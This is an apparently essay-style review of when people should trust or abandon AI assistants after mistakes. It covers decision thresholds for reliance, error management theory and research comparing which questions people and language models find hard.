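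Not all human errors are lapses, either. A clerk who has learned the wrong rule will apply it every day, and so will colleagues who took the same course. If the correlation between human errors is 0.2, in the middle of the range Spiro cites, ten people provide only as much information as 3.6 independent sources. People and machines differ in how much of their error is shared, but neither is at the extreme assumed in the argument.

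### Whether a machine can learn from its mistake

Copying also spreads repairs. If a developer corrects how the program handles dates, every firm that installs the update gets the correction, whereas 1,000 clerks would each have to learn it. Chen describes the supply of language models as "fast-churning", so an old error, like an old success, may be weak evidence about the assistant a user has today.

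But a new version may keep the old weakness. A developer can fix the answer to the one question that people complained about and leave the answers to similar questions as they were. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make errors that are more alike, which also suggests that progress does not automatically remove shared faults.

Many people doubt that algorithms can improve at all. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, told 200 people that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality traits correctly 80% of the time. Participants rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.77 out of 7 and the algorithm's at 4.48. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 against 4.62), despite the identical records.

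In a later study, 300 people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm, with a chance of a $1 bonus if they picked the more accurate one. The share who chose the algorithm depended on what they knew about it:

| What participants read about the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its record | 26.7% |
| 80% correct | 50.5% |
| 60% correct in the first 3 months, 70% in the first 6, 80% in the first year | 66.3% |

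Reich and colleagues attribute the last increase to evidence of learning, but participants may also have inferred that the improving algorithm was already more accurate. Assuming a steady workload, if it was right 60% of the time over the first three months and 70% over the first six, it was right about 80% of the time in months four to six. By the same reasoning, it was right about 90% of the time in the second half of the year. Choosing it over an algorithm with a constant 80% accuracy would then make sense even for someone who expected no further improvement.

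A study about choosing art avoids this problem by giving separate figures for each year, rising from 55% to 65%, and comparing them with a constant 65%. Preference for the algorithm rose from 41 to 48 on a 100-point scale where 50 meant no preference. Evidence of learning seems to matter, but less than the table suggests.

Reich and colleagues call the belief that algorithms cannot learn "often faulty", on the grounds that nearly all algorithms on the market are constantly updated. Whether it is faulty depends on the system and the period. The belief is true of a fixed formula, such as the statistical model in the 2015 experiments. It is also largely true of a chat assistant between updates, because the underlying model normally stays the same while people use it. If a user points out that she needs her car at the car wash, the assistant can use the correction for the rest of the conversation,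 and some assistants save notes for later ones, but the correction does not change the model that other users rely on.

The belief is false over a longer period if the developer collects such errors and trains the next version on them. A user cannot tell from the words "machine learning" whether this happens, since they may describe only how the developer built the system. Yet in another of Reich and colleagues' studies, changing the label from "algorithm" to "machine learning algorithm" raised the share of people who preferred its judgment of an artwork to their own from 43.6% to 66.7%. Better evidence of whether the system learns from its errors would be the new version's answers to unfamiliar questions of the kind the old one got wrong.

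## Whether unequal costs justify distrust

Whether a user should rely on an assistant depends on how much harm its mistakes do, as well as on how reliable she thinks it is. If a wrong answer does far more harm than a right one does good, she may be right to stop using an assistant she still considers very reliable.

### The point at which reliance stops paying

Suppose the assistant is right with probability p. Compared with doing the task herself, she gains G from a right output and loses L from a wrong one. She comes out ahead on average if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which gives a simple rule:

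> rely if p / (1 − p) > L / G

| Loss from a wrong output ÷ gain from a right one | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

Suppose a right output from an AI assistant saves a user 10 minutes and a wrong one takes her 190 minutes to repair. One wrong output then cancels the time saved by 19 right ones, so she should rely on the assistant only if she thinks it is right more than 95% of the time. If one error lowers her estimate from 96% to 94%, she should go from using it for every such task to using it for none.

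Near the threshold, the choice makes little difference. Relying on the assistant saves her an average of 2 minutes per task at 96% and loses her 2 minutes at 94%.

She can also keep using the assistant and check its work. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) lets its simulated users solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the answer and spend effort verifying it. If checking takes 4 minutes and catches every mistake, it saves her an average of 5.4 minutes per task at 94% accuracy, which is better than either accepting answers unchecked or quitting. Unequal costs therefore justify quitting mainly when checking takes nearly as long as the work itself or misses too many errors.

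Little was at stake in the car wash case, so the harm from errors matters there only if the user takes the answer as a sign that the assistant will also fail when much more is at stake.

### An inherited lean toward caution

Some psychologists think that evolution built a similar rule into the human mind. Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed *error management theory* in 2000, originally to explain how men and women misread each other's romantic interest. Seixas and Al-Shawaf (2023) write in *Error Management Theory and the Evolution of Cognitive Bias* that the theory predicts a bias when people are uncertain, one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, and both of these conditions persist over evolutionary time. Natural selection then favours minds that lean toward the less harmful mistake, even if they make more mistakes in total.

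The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls the same idea the *smoke detector principle*. A good smoke detector sometimes goes off for burnt toast, because a false alarm is only a nuisance but a missed fire can kill. If a missed threat does 100 times as much harm as a needless panic, it is better to panic whenever the chance of a threat is above 1%, and most panics may then be false alarms. Experiments provide evidence for biases of this kind. John Neuhoff predicted and found that listeners overestimate how close an approaching sound is, which gives them more time to get out of the way.

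A user can go wrong by trusting a flawed machine or by distrusting a sound one. If the first mistake usually does more harm, error management theory suggests that the user will lean toward distrust, and one vivid error by the machine may be enough to trigger it.

Applying the theory to automation is an extrapolation, because none of Seixas and Al-Shawaf's examples involves machines and no study appears to have tested whether the theory explains distrust of automation. The third condition is also a problem, because our distant ancestors did not use automation. A defender would have to assume that an older response, such as wariness of a food or a companion that once did harm, now extends to machines. But wariness that evolved for companions should make people at least as harsh toward a person who errs as toward a machine that does, whereas the evidence for asymmetrical forgiveness suggests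 that they are harsher toward machines.

*Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* bears indirectly on the role of costs. Human experts in that study were more likely to accept an AI's advice when it recommended one option than when it recommended another, but the researchers did not find this asymmetry for human advice. Unequal costs could explain the pattern for AI advice, since one recommendation may be riskier to follow, but the risk would be the same if the advice came from a person.

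### Cautious action and false belief

Even if people evolved to be cautious, unequal costs would justify acting cautiously but not holding a false belief. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, raise this objection against error management theory in general. They distinguish a bias in behaviour, making one kind of mistake more often than another, from a bias in belief, departing systematically from Bayes' rule. Even a person with perfectly accurate beliefs will show a bias in behaviour when the costs of the two mistakes are sufficiently unequal.

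Their example is the actor George Clooney meeting women in a bar. Suppose a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that a 1% chance of success is enough for him to approach someone. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets. He will get slapped 98% of the time and look deluded, even though all his beliefs are true.

McKay and Efferson also calculate how strong a belief has to be before a person acts to avoid the costlier mistake. If choices contain no random noise, the minimum is 1/(1 + z), where z is the cost of the worse mistake divided by the cost of the other. A user should therefore stop relying on the assistant when the chance of a wrong output reaches this threshold, which is 50% when the costs are equal, 20% when the ratio is 4 and 5% when it is 19. The threshold falls fastest when the costs first become unequal,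 so strong caution doesn't require extreme costs or a distorted belief.

We can therefore infer little about her beliefs from her behaviour alone. A user who quits after an error may think that the assistant is less reliable than she had assumed. She may instead think that its mistakes are more harmful, or be surer that her task is one where mistakes do serious harm. A vivid error could plausibly change all three beliefs. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that, conversely, feedback can change what people report believing about an AI without changing how much they rely on it.

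Suppose the user's evidence supports an estimate of 94%. She should stop using the assistant for invoices, where the cost ratio is 19, but keep using it for letters, where the ratio is 4 and 80% is good enough. If her worry about invoices lowers her estimate to 75%, she will stop using it for both, because the false estimate affects every decision that depends on it. A cautious policy would affect only the tasks where mistakes are costly.

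Defenders of error management theory can reply that evolved minds may not be able to adjust belief and action separately. McKay and Efferson accept that a biased belief can be useful when the mind can't form accurate ones, for instance because the necessary brain circuitry would use too much energy. If a person can't estimate accurately when an approaching object will arrive, it is better to expect it too early than too late. But they note that one version of this reply assumes a general-purpose mind that must trade accuracy in one area against accuracy in another. This fits poorly with evolutionary psychology, which usually treats the mind as a set of specialised parts that selection could improve separately.

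*Evolving beliefs* reports that Haselton, Buss and Johnson go further, arguing that actually holding a false belief may produce useful behaviour more effectively than following a cautious policy. A frightened person may act faster than one who is calculating odds.

This reply could explain why a user lowers her estimate too far, but it doesn't make the lower estimate correct. It is also weaker when she has time to think. Someone deciding whether to renew a software subscription can write down the error rate separately from the harm an error would do, which an ancestor fleeing a predator could not.

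An experiment could show whether the harm from a machine's errors distorts beliefs about how often it errs, but participants would need a reason to give accurate answers. McKay and Efferson discuss a study in which people predicted a random sequence of hits and misses and tended to expect streaks. Every guessing strategy earned the same on average, so even a person who knew the sequence was random had no reason to guess differently. To avoid this problem, researchers could pay participants for accurate estimates of a machine's error rate and separately vary how much they lose when it errs. If larger losses made participants rely on the machine less without changing their estimates, they would only be acting cautiously. If they also gave higher estimates of its error rate, the losses would be distorting their beliefs.

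### When refusing the machine is the costly mistake

The 95% threshold assumed that the user makes no mistakes when she does the work herself. If she is right 92% of the time and her mistakes are just as expensive, an assistant that is right 94% of the time will save her money. The more each mistake costs, the more she saves by using the assistant. High stakes favour the option with the lower expected loss. That may be the assistant, unless its mistakes are larger than hers, as they can be when losses are fat-tailed.

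Pilots face this problem with systems that take control of an aircraft to stop it from hitting the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes a study in which a pilot said that one mistake by such a system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Suppose a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. Pilots should then keep the system on as long as more than about 1 in 10,000 of its interventions prevents a crash. The smoke detector principle here supports tolerating a machine's false alarms, even though it seemed to support distrust of machines.

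*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that trusting an AI too much did more damage than trusting it too little. The paper models users who take turns judging whether a news story is true. Each user has a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and also sees an AI's verdict and earlier users' judgments. If users believe that the AI is at least as accurate as their own impressions, they all follow it, and their judgments no longer reflect those impressions. In simulations of 50 users each, trusting an AI that was right only 55% of the time reduced the accuracy of the crowd's final verdict from about 77% to 55%. Trusting an accurate AI too little only left some of its information unused.

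The table applies their formulas to three AIs. In the middle column, users give the AI some weight but less than their own impressions.

| AI's true accuracy | Crowd gives the AI some weight | Crowd follows the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 55% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% |

Following the weakest AI lowers the crowd's accuracy by 22 points, whereas discounting the strongest lowers it by 8. But abandoning the strongest AI entirely would lower accuracy by at least 20 points, about as much as following the weakest. This is because, in the same model, a crowd with no AI is right between 70% and 75% of the time, depending on how users break ties.

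For someone who judges alone, the asymmetry can reverse, so that distrusting a good AI does more harm than trusting a weak one. If her own impressions are right 70% of the time, she loses 15 percentage points of accuracy by following the AI that is right 55% of the time, and misses out on 25 by ignoring the one that is right 95% of the time. The simulation gives a news platform good reason to worry about promoting a weak AI, but it doesn't show that an individual user should lean toward distrust.

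A platform needs a more accurate AI if endorsing a falsehood does more harm than missing a truth. Lu and colleagues calculate that when the two errors are equally harmful, letting the AI lead is worthwhile only if it is right more than 84.5% of the time. When endorsing a falsehood is five times as harmful, the threshold under their formula is about 96%.

Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment suggests that real users often err in the other direction. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people's first impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time. When participants saw the AI's verdict after forming an impression, they gave it about half the weight of that impression on average. Under Bayes' rule, it should have had about 18 times the weight of the impression, though this figure is very sensitive to the impressions' accuracy because they were barely better than guesses. About a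 fifth of participants belonged to a group that gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression.

### What a user stops learning when she quits

A user who stops relying on an assistant may also stop seeing how well it performs, so she won't find out if she has underestimated it. But a user who has overestimated it will keep using it and discover its mistakes. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after the idea that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold stoves too.

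Suppose many users have the same assistant, which is right 95% of the time. They all start with the correct estimate and a prior worth 20 trials, update by the counting model, and quit if their estimate falls below 92%. Any failure in the first four tasks makes a user quit, and about 19% of users will see one. These users weighed their evidence correctly, but they are left with an estimate that is too low and get no further evidence to correct it.

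In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) shows that the effect arises even when people only use something less after a bad start, rather than quitting altogether. In one example, a learner tries an option whose average payoff is zero. After two tries, she tries it ten more times if her average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. Her first two payoffs therefore make up two-thirds of her observations after a bad start but only a sixth after a good one. About 59% of such learners end with a negative average, although each has simply averaged the payoffs she saw.

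Bayesian learners avoid part of this problem because they give small samples little weight. Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average, but when payoffs are normally distributed, the standard case, more than half of the learners still end up underestimating the true average payoff. Most users could therefore underrate an assistant even if none of them reasons badly.

The threshold rule leaves out this loss because it treats each task as if no others would follow. A user who expects to face the same kind of task for years has a reason to keep testing the assistant when her estimate falls slightly below the threshold. She risks a small loss on a few tasks, but if the assistant turns out to be good, she benefits on all the later ones. She does not have this reason if she cannot recognise the assistant's mistakes.

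A doctor may learn whether a machine was right to recommend a biopsy only if she performs the biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, call the resulting distortion *verification bias*. In their model, a decision maker doesn't know whether her machine is better or worse than she is, and she updates her belief about this only from cases where she acts.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. A better machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, while a worse machine flags 70% and 20%. A doctor has the better machine but doesn't know it. She performs a biopsy on everyone it flags, so she sees 45 correct warnings and 95 false alarms. Each correct warning multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by about 1.3, but each false alarm halves them, so she soon concludes that she has the worse one. She never learns that the machine correctly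 cleared 855 healthy patients. If she had also counted those patients and the 5 ill ones it missed, she would have reached the opposite conclusion.

Unlike the user who quits, this doctor keeps receiving evidence. Once she distrusts the machine, she uses her own judgment to decide whom to biopsy, and the results show whether the machine's warnings and all-clears were right. Her trust then recovers, she follows the machine again, and false alarms accumulate as before. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when cases needing action are rare enough, her belief about a better machine never settles. When such cases are common, she eventually recognises a better machine, but selective checking may also lead her to accept a worse one.

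Experiments that repeatedly show people an algorithm's advice are consistent with the idea that exposure helps trust recover. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller studied a small sample of 87 people who made successive forecasts and received one piece of bad advice from an otherwise good algorithm. They did not confirm aversion immediately after the bad advice, and reliance tended to grow over time. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* found that people penalised inaccurate algorithms more than equally inaccurate humans, but the penalty was strongest at first and tended to fade.

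But missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) had people play rock–paper–scissors repeatedly with advice from an algorithm. After every round, players saw both the result of their choice and what would have happened with the other choice, so those who refused the advice still learned whether it was good. Refusing the advice still made them more likely to refuse it again, whereas after accepting it, their reaction depended on the result.

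Users who stay with a chat assistant may not learn much either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that clear feedback may be rare outside the laboratory. A job application could fail for many reasons besides an assistant's advice, and some historical or political questions are never settled. Continued use corrects a low estimate of the assistant only if the user can tell when it is right.

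### A preference for being exactly right

Some people may reject an algorithm because of how they feel about different sizes of error, even when money is not their main concern. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti propose that people have *diminishing sensitivity* to forecasting error, meaning that the first unit of error bothers them most and each further unit bothers them less.

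Suppose a person's forecasts are exactly right half the time and off by 40 points the other half, while an algorithm's are always off by 15. The algorithm's average error is smaller, at 15 points compared with the person's 20. But if a user's annoyance equals the square root of the error, it averages 3.2 with the person's forecasts and 3.9 with the algorithm's. She will prefer the person even though she knows the algorithm is more accurate on average.

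Dietvorst and Bharti found support for this in nine studies with 4,820 participants. People were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. They chose the method they thought more likely to give a near-perfect answer and, other things being equal, preferred methods whose performance varied more. In another study, described by Chicago Booth, participants who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept using human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better.

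Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the task. Someone opening a safe gains nothing from a nearly correct combination, so she should care only about the chance of an exact answer. A shop owner who orders too much fresh food loses more money the further the forecast is off, so he should care about the size of the error.

The preference for near-perfect answers may explain part of the 2015 algorithm aversion results, because the statistical model was usually somewhat wrong. But it does not easily explain why, in the first experiment, most people who had seen both forecasters bet on themselves, even though they expected, on average, that the model would come within 5 percentiles more often. That preference should have led them to choose the model, unless they wanted forecasts even closer than 5 percentiles.

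Diminishing sensitivity to error also poorly explains a heavy reaction to one absurd mistake. Someone with this trait should mind an enormous error only a little more than a moderate one, and be drawn to a forecaster that is often exactly right and occasionally far off. A chat assistant that does weeks of good work and then fails the car wash question fits that description.

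## Whether language models that fail easy questions also fail hard ones

Someone who takes an absurd mistake as a sign of low ability assumes that questions people find easy are also easy for the machine, and that a machine that fails more of these questions than other machines do will also fail more of the hard ones. The ability model includes both assumptions, but one can be true without the other.

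Researchers test the assumption about easy questions by checking which questions a single model gets wrong. *Human difficulty* is the share of people who fail a question, and *difficulty concordance* is the degree to which a system errs more often on questions that more people fail. Testing the assumption about rivals means ranking several models on easy questions and again on hard ones. The rankings could match even without concordance. For example, if every model did worse at spelling than at calculus, the best model might still lead in both.

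### No safe zone

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) measured concordance in several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT and Meta's LLaMA. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information such as dates. Concordance was positive, meaning that questions that were easy for people were generally easy for the models too. But the models still made mistakes on the easiest questions. In a Universitat Politècnica de València press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, one of the researchers said there is no "safe zone" where users can trust a model to work perfectly.

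According to the release, newer models improved mainly on difficult tasks. The researchers concluded that the mismatch with human expectations had got worse, although Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had predicted in 2022 that it might diminish over time.

A larger gain on hard tasks than on easy ones is not by itself evidence against the ability model. In the Rasch model, raising a system's ability from 2 to 3 lifts its accuracy on a hard task (difficulty 2) from 50% to 73%. Its accuracy on an easy task (difficulty −2) rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%, because there was little room to improve. The share of failures removed is a more informative measure, and in this example it is 63% on the easy task and 46% on the hard one.

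In a later collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues show that OpenAI's o1-preview could unscramble "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They picked these pairs to illustrate the problem, so they establish that such errors happened, but not how often. All the models in the collection date from 2024.

### How well human difficulty predicts a model's errors

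The lowest estimates of concordance come from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They collected results from more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of test questions and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for machines. They compared these estimates with school grade level, number of reasoning steps, answer length and, for one set, experts' ratings.

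Most sets showed little or no positive correlation. The highest values were 0.56 for answer length in one set of mathematics problems and 0.49 for reasoning steps in another. Neither measure was consistent across sets, and in the set where answer length reached 0.56, the correlation for reasoning steps was −0.08.

None of these measures is based on how many people get a question wrong. Grade level reflects when schools teach a topic, and a fact that pupils learn late may still be simple. A long answer may be tedious rather than hard. The low correlations show that such labels poorly predict how difficult a question is for a machine, but the correlations could be low even if people and machines failed exactly the same questions.

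Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the words that people and models missed in 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players list the words they can make from seven letters. They had the results of 10,000 players per puzzle. The correlation between how often people missed a word and how often a model did ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, and the stronger models were at the top of that range.

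They also list ten words that more than 80% of people found and the models missed more than 92% of the time. For example, 91% of people found "data" and the models missed it 94% of the time. For "illicit" the figures were 84% and 98%.

The miss rates partly reflect which models the study included. Of its 39 model settings, 30 used Qwen3, a family of open models whose best setting found only 23% of the valid words. But the stronger models had trouble with "data" too. Even if every success with it came from the other nine settings, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, those nine found it at most 27% of the time, while GPT-5-mini's best setting found 68% of all words. Leaving a word off a long list is, however, a milder failure than getting it wrong when asked about it.

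A low human score may also mean that a task's official answers are doubtful rather than that the task is hard. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. People scored only 45.8% when labelling emotions, and they often disagreed with one another.

Across the 14 combinations of task and language in their results, people's scores and the models' average scores correlate at about 0.67. Much of this correlation reflects differences between kinds of task, which the researchers also scored in different ways. Within one kind of task, the models' scores can stay the same where people's scores differ. For example, people scored 95.0 on classifying Arabic texts and 70.3 on English ones, while the models averaged about 69 on both.

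*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short written answers. How hard human markers found a question to mark had no observed effect on how well the models marked it. Some of the questions that human markers found easiest were the hardest for the models. However, the results cover only ten exam questions, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

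A November 2026 study of Dutch word puzzles gives the clearest picture of recent models. van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, wrote puzzles with three clues that point to different meanings of one word. A football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a legal profession all lead to *advocaat*. Three people tried each of the 200 test puzzles. The table shows how often four of the models failed:

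| People who solved the puzzle | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 96.5% | 78.7% | 68.6% | 27.5% |
| One | 93.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Two | 98.1% | 58.5% | 31.4% | 6.6% |
| All three | 91.8% | 44.2% | 21.1% | 4.7% |

The three stronger models failed less often as the groups got easier. Three people are too few to measure a puzzle's difficulty well, so the true link between difficulty and failure is probably stronger than the table shows. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, failed about one in twenty attempts at puzzles that everyone had solved.

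### Whether better models are better at both

In the Dutch results, the models that did worse on easy puzzles also tended to do worse on hard ones. Van Noord and Voors tested 27 model settings and ranked them by accuracy twice, once on the puzzles nobody solved and once on the puzzles everybody solved. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96.

A correlation that high is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong. Among the six settings of OpenAI's proprietary models, the correlation is 0.77, and some rankings reverse between hard and easy puzzles. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna with its reasoning switched off did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on the puzzles nobody solved (34.9% against 31.4%), but worse on those everybody solved (72.2% against 78.9%). These gaps amount to only a few puzzles.

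Under the ability model, failing an easy puzzle is stronger evidence of weakness than failing a hard one, and the results partly support this. Suppose a user doesn't know whether she has GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure on a puzzle that everyone solved is 4.5 times as likely with GPT-4.1 as with GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas a failure on one that nobody solved is only 2.5 times as likely. But the ratio is about 5 for the two groups of puzzles in between, so apart from the hardest puzzles, difficulty makes little difference to the strength of the evidence.

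The Rasch model, which describes each system's ability with one number, also implies that the better system's odds of success are higher by the same factor at every level of difficulty. For these two language models, the factors are 5.8, 9.4, 6.5 and 5.4, from the hardest group of puzzles to the easiest. These are reasonably close to constant given that each group has only about 50 puzzles, so a single ability number describes each language model fairly well on this one kind of task.

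Between GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026), the failure rate fell by 78% on the puzzles everyone solved and by 60% on those nobody solved. By contrast, the Valencia team reported that earlier models had improved little on easy tasks.

The same questions also tend to be hard for different models. Kordi and colleagues tested their machine-based difficulty scores on the Qwen3 family, which they had not used to produce the scores. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. A new model is therefore likely to fail a question that many other models have failed, however easy or hard people think it is.

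Easy and hard questions may still draw on different skills. Kordi and colleagues also trained seven small and medium-sized models on questions from one level of difficulty at a time. The training helped most with questions of similar difficulty and less with others, and it sometimes made a model worse at much easier or harder ones. If a single ability produced all the right answers, training on hard questions should have helped with easy ones.

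One explanation is that stronger models do better on both easy and hard questions because their developers improve many skills at once. If so, a strong model could still have a weakness that nobody worked on. A user can then expect a model that often fails easy questions to be worse overall, but she can't conclude from one easy failure that it lacks the skills for hard ones.

### Where easy failures come from

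A common explanation for language models' spelling mistakes is *tokenization*. Before a model processes a text, software divides it into tokens, which are chunks that often contain several letters, and replaces each chunk with a number. A model given the word "illicit" may therefore receive only a number for the chunk that contains the double l, not the letters themselves.

Tuck and Verma found that within the Qwen3 family, where every model splits words into tokens in the same way, the number of tokens in a word did not help predict whether the models would miss it after they controlled for the word's length. They suggest instead that models favour letter patterns that are common in ordinary text and so miss valid but unusual words, though their experiment did not test this hypothesis.

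Tokenization may matter more in other tasks. Hardy points out that children often spell words as they sound. A human marker can usually tell what the child meant, but the spelling may look unlike anything in the model's training data. In a separate demonstration, adding one or two spaces at the start or end of a prompt, which no human reader would care about, led a model to write a very different document.

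Other failures on easy questions come from missing training data. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open models on 8,640 French quiz questions covering 288 topics, each with four possible answers. Average accuracy was 60% on beginner questions, 52% on intermediate ones and 48% on expert ones, so questions that are harder for people were broadly harder for the models too. But models could still miss facts that are well known to people. Only four of the 30 correctly identified what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, received at a market, although all 30 picked the correct diameter of the golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville.

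On the models' six worst topics, their accuracy at every difficulty level was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Five French speakers who answered the same questions did better than the models, and their accuracy fell gradually as the questions got harder. Mosolova and Seddah conclude that difficulty no longer affects accuracy when a model lacks knowledge of a topic.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison supports it less than it appears to. The researchers chose these topics because the models scored badly on them, and scores already near 25% have little room to fall. In a preliminary test, two of the models improved when they could search the web, which is better evidence that the models lacked information. As in Gans's model of gaps, a failure of this kind is weak evidence of how well a language model does on other topics.

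Misleading wording can make a model fail even when it has the information it needs. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each of 60 graduate-level economics problems. The passages did not change the right answers, but they lowered the accuracy of 38 models by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as those that can't reason.

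The irrelevant passage reduced accuracy most on the problems that the models rated as easy. The models also rated a problem as easier when it contained the passage, although they got it wrong more often. A user therefore can't protect herself by asking the model to rate a question's difficulty. However, Akimitsu's problems are hard for people, so the experiment shows that misleading wording can cause errors, but not how often it does so on easy questions.

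### Twelve models on impossible tasks

Wu and colleagues' questions, which resemble the car wash one, use four kinds of impossible task:

- **A missing property:** carrying water in a slotted spoon.
- **The wrong surroundings:** using a lighter 50 metres under water.
- **An impossible sequence or bodily feat:** buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- **An invalid substitute:** paying with a photograph of banknotes.

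Almost anyone can see what is wrong in these plain versions, but the more distracting numbers a question contained, the more often the models fell for it. Wu and colleagues distinguished between responses that refused the impossible task, those that mentioned the problem but carried on anyway, and those that never mentioned it:

| Model | Refused the task | Mentioned the problem but carried on | Never mentioned it |
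|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |

Wu and colleagues say that resistance to these traps closely follows general reasoning ability. The overall ranking supports this, since the latest Claude and GPT models in the study did best. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, refused less often than DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025. GLM-5.1 missed the problem slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.7 did, yet refused only half as often, because it usually mentioned the problem and then carried on. A wrong answer from GLM-5.1 is therefore weak evidence that it missed the trap.

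Which model does best also depends on the kind of trap. GPT-5.5 refused 52.8% of the tasks with a missing property, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 30.3%. Claude was ahead on the other three kinds, by 20 points on impossible sequences and bodily feats. A user who compared the two on only a few missing-property tasks would pick GPT-5.5, even though it does worse on most other traps.

As further evidence, Wu and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the results and found that its ability scores ranked the 12 language models almost exactly as their raw scores did. This match adds no evidence, because when every language model answers every question, a Rasch model ranks them by the number they got right, whether or not a single ability explains the results.

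Wu and colleagues also examined which models fail together. For each pair, they divided the number of questions that both models failed by the number that at least one failed. The weaker open models overlapped most, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the rest. They infer that models below a certain ability share blind spots, and that training methods also affect which questions a model fails.

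Their measure exaggerates the similarity of weak models, because models that fail nearly every question must overlap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 failed about 88% and 91% of the questions, so their overlap would be about 81% even if their failures were unrelated. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed about 45% and 55%, so their overlap would be 33%. Only overlap above these levels would be evidence of shared weaknesses.

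Part of the ranking may also come from how Wu and colleagues chose their questions. They kept those that fooled one strong model, which puts any similar model at a disadvantage. The failures are also easier to prevent than one would expect from the scores. Instructing the two models they tested to check first whether a task was possible substantially raised the refusal rate.

### Why the studies disagree

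Studies disagree partly because they measure human difficulty differently. Labels such as grade level give correlations around zero on most question sets, while counts of people's mistakes give moderate ones. The model's strength also matters. A model that fails almost everything, as Mistral 7B did with the Dutch puzzles, has little room to do worse on hard questions, so its concordance will look low.

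The largest differences probably come from the tasks. People and models find the same questions hard when the same thing makes them hard. Van Noord and Voors found that puzzles with common answers were easier for both. The answer's frequency in Dutch newspapers had a correlation of 0.45 with the models' accuracy and 0.34 with people's. Rare words are hard for both because both learn words by encountering them. But an unusual spelling or an irrelevant distance can make a model fail while barely affecting a person, and then the two no longer find the same questions hard.

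How the questions were found also matters. The word puzzles and quiz questions came from material written for people, without regard to what models could do. Wu and colleagues looked for questions that models fail. The car wash question went through a similar selection, because people shared it on social media after assistants had got it wrong. Famous machine errors are therefore likely to involve questions whose difficulty differs between people and models.

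How much the user can learn from an assistant's error depends on why she asked the question. If the assistant fails an ordinary easy question that came up in her work, the moderate concordance in the word-puzzle studies gives her some reason to think less of its ability. If she asked the question because assistants are well known for failing it, the error gives her much less reason to do so.

### The strongest models of late 2026

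The best models can now prove major theorems, but they still fall short on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

An earlier round of these tests had a similar outcome. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

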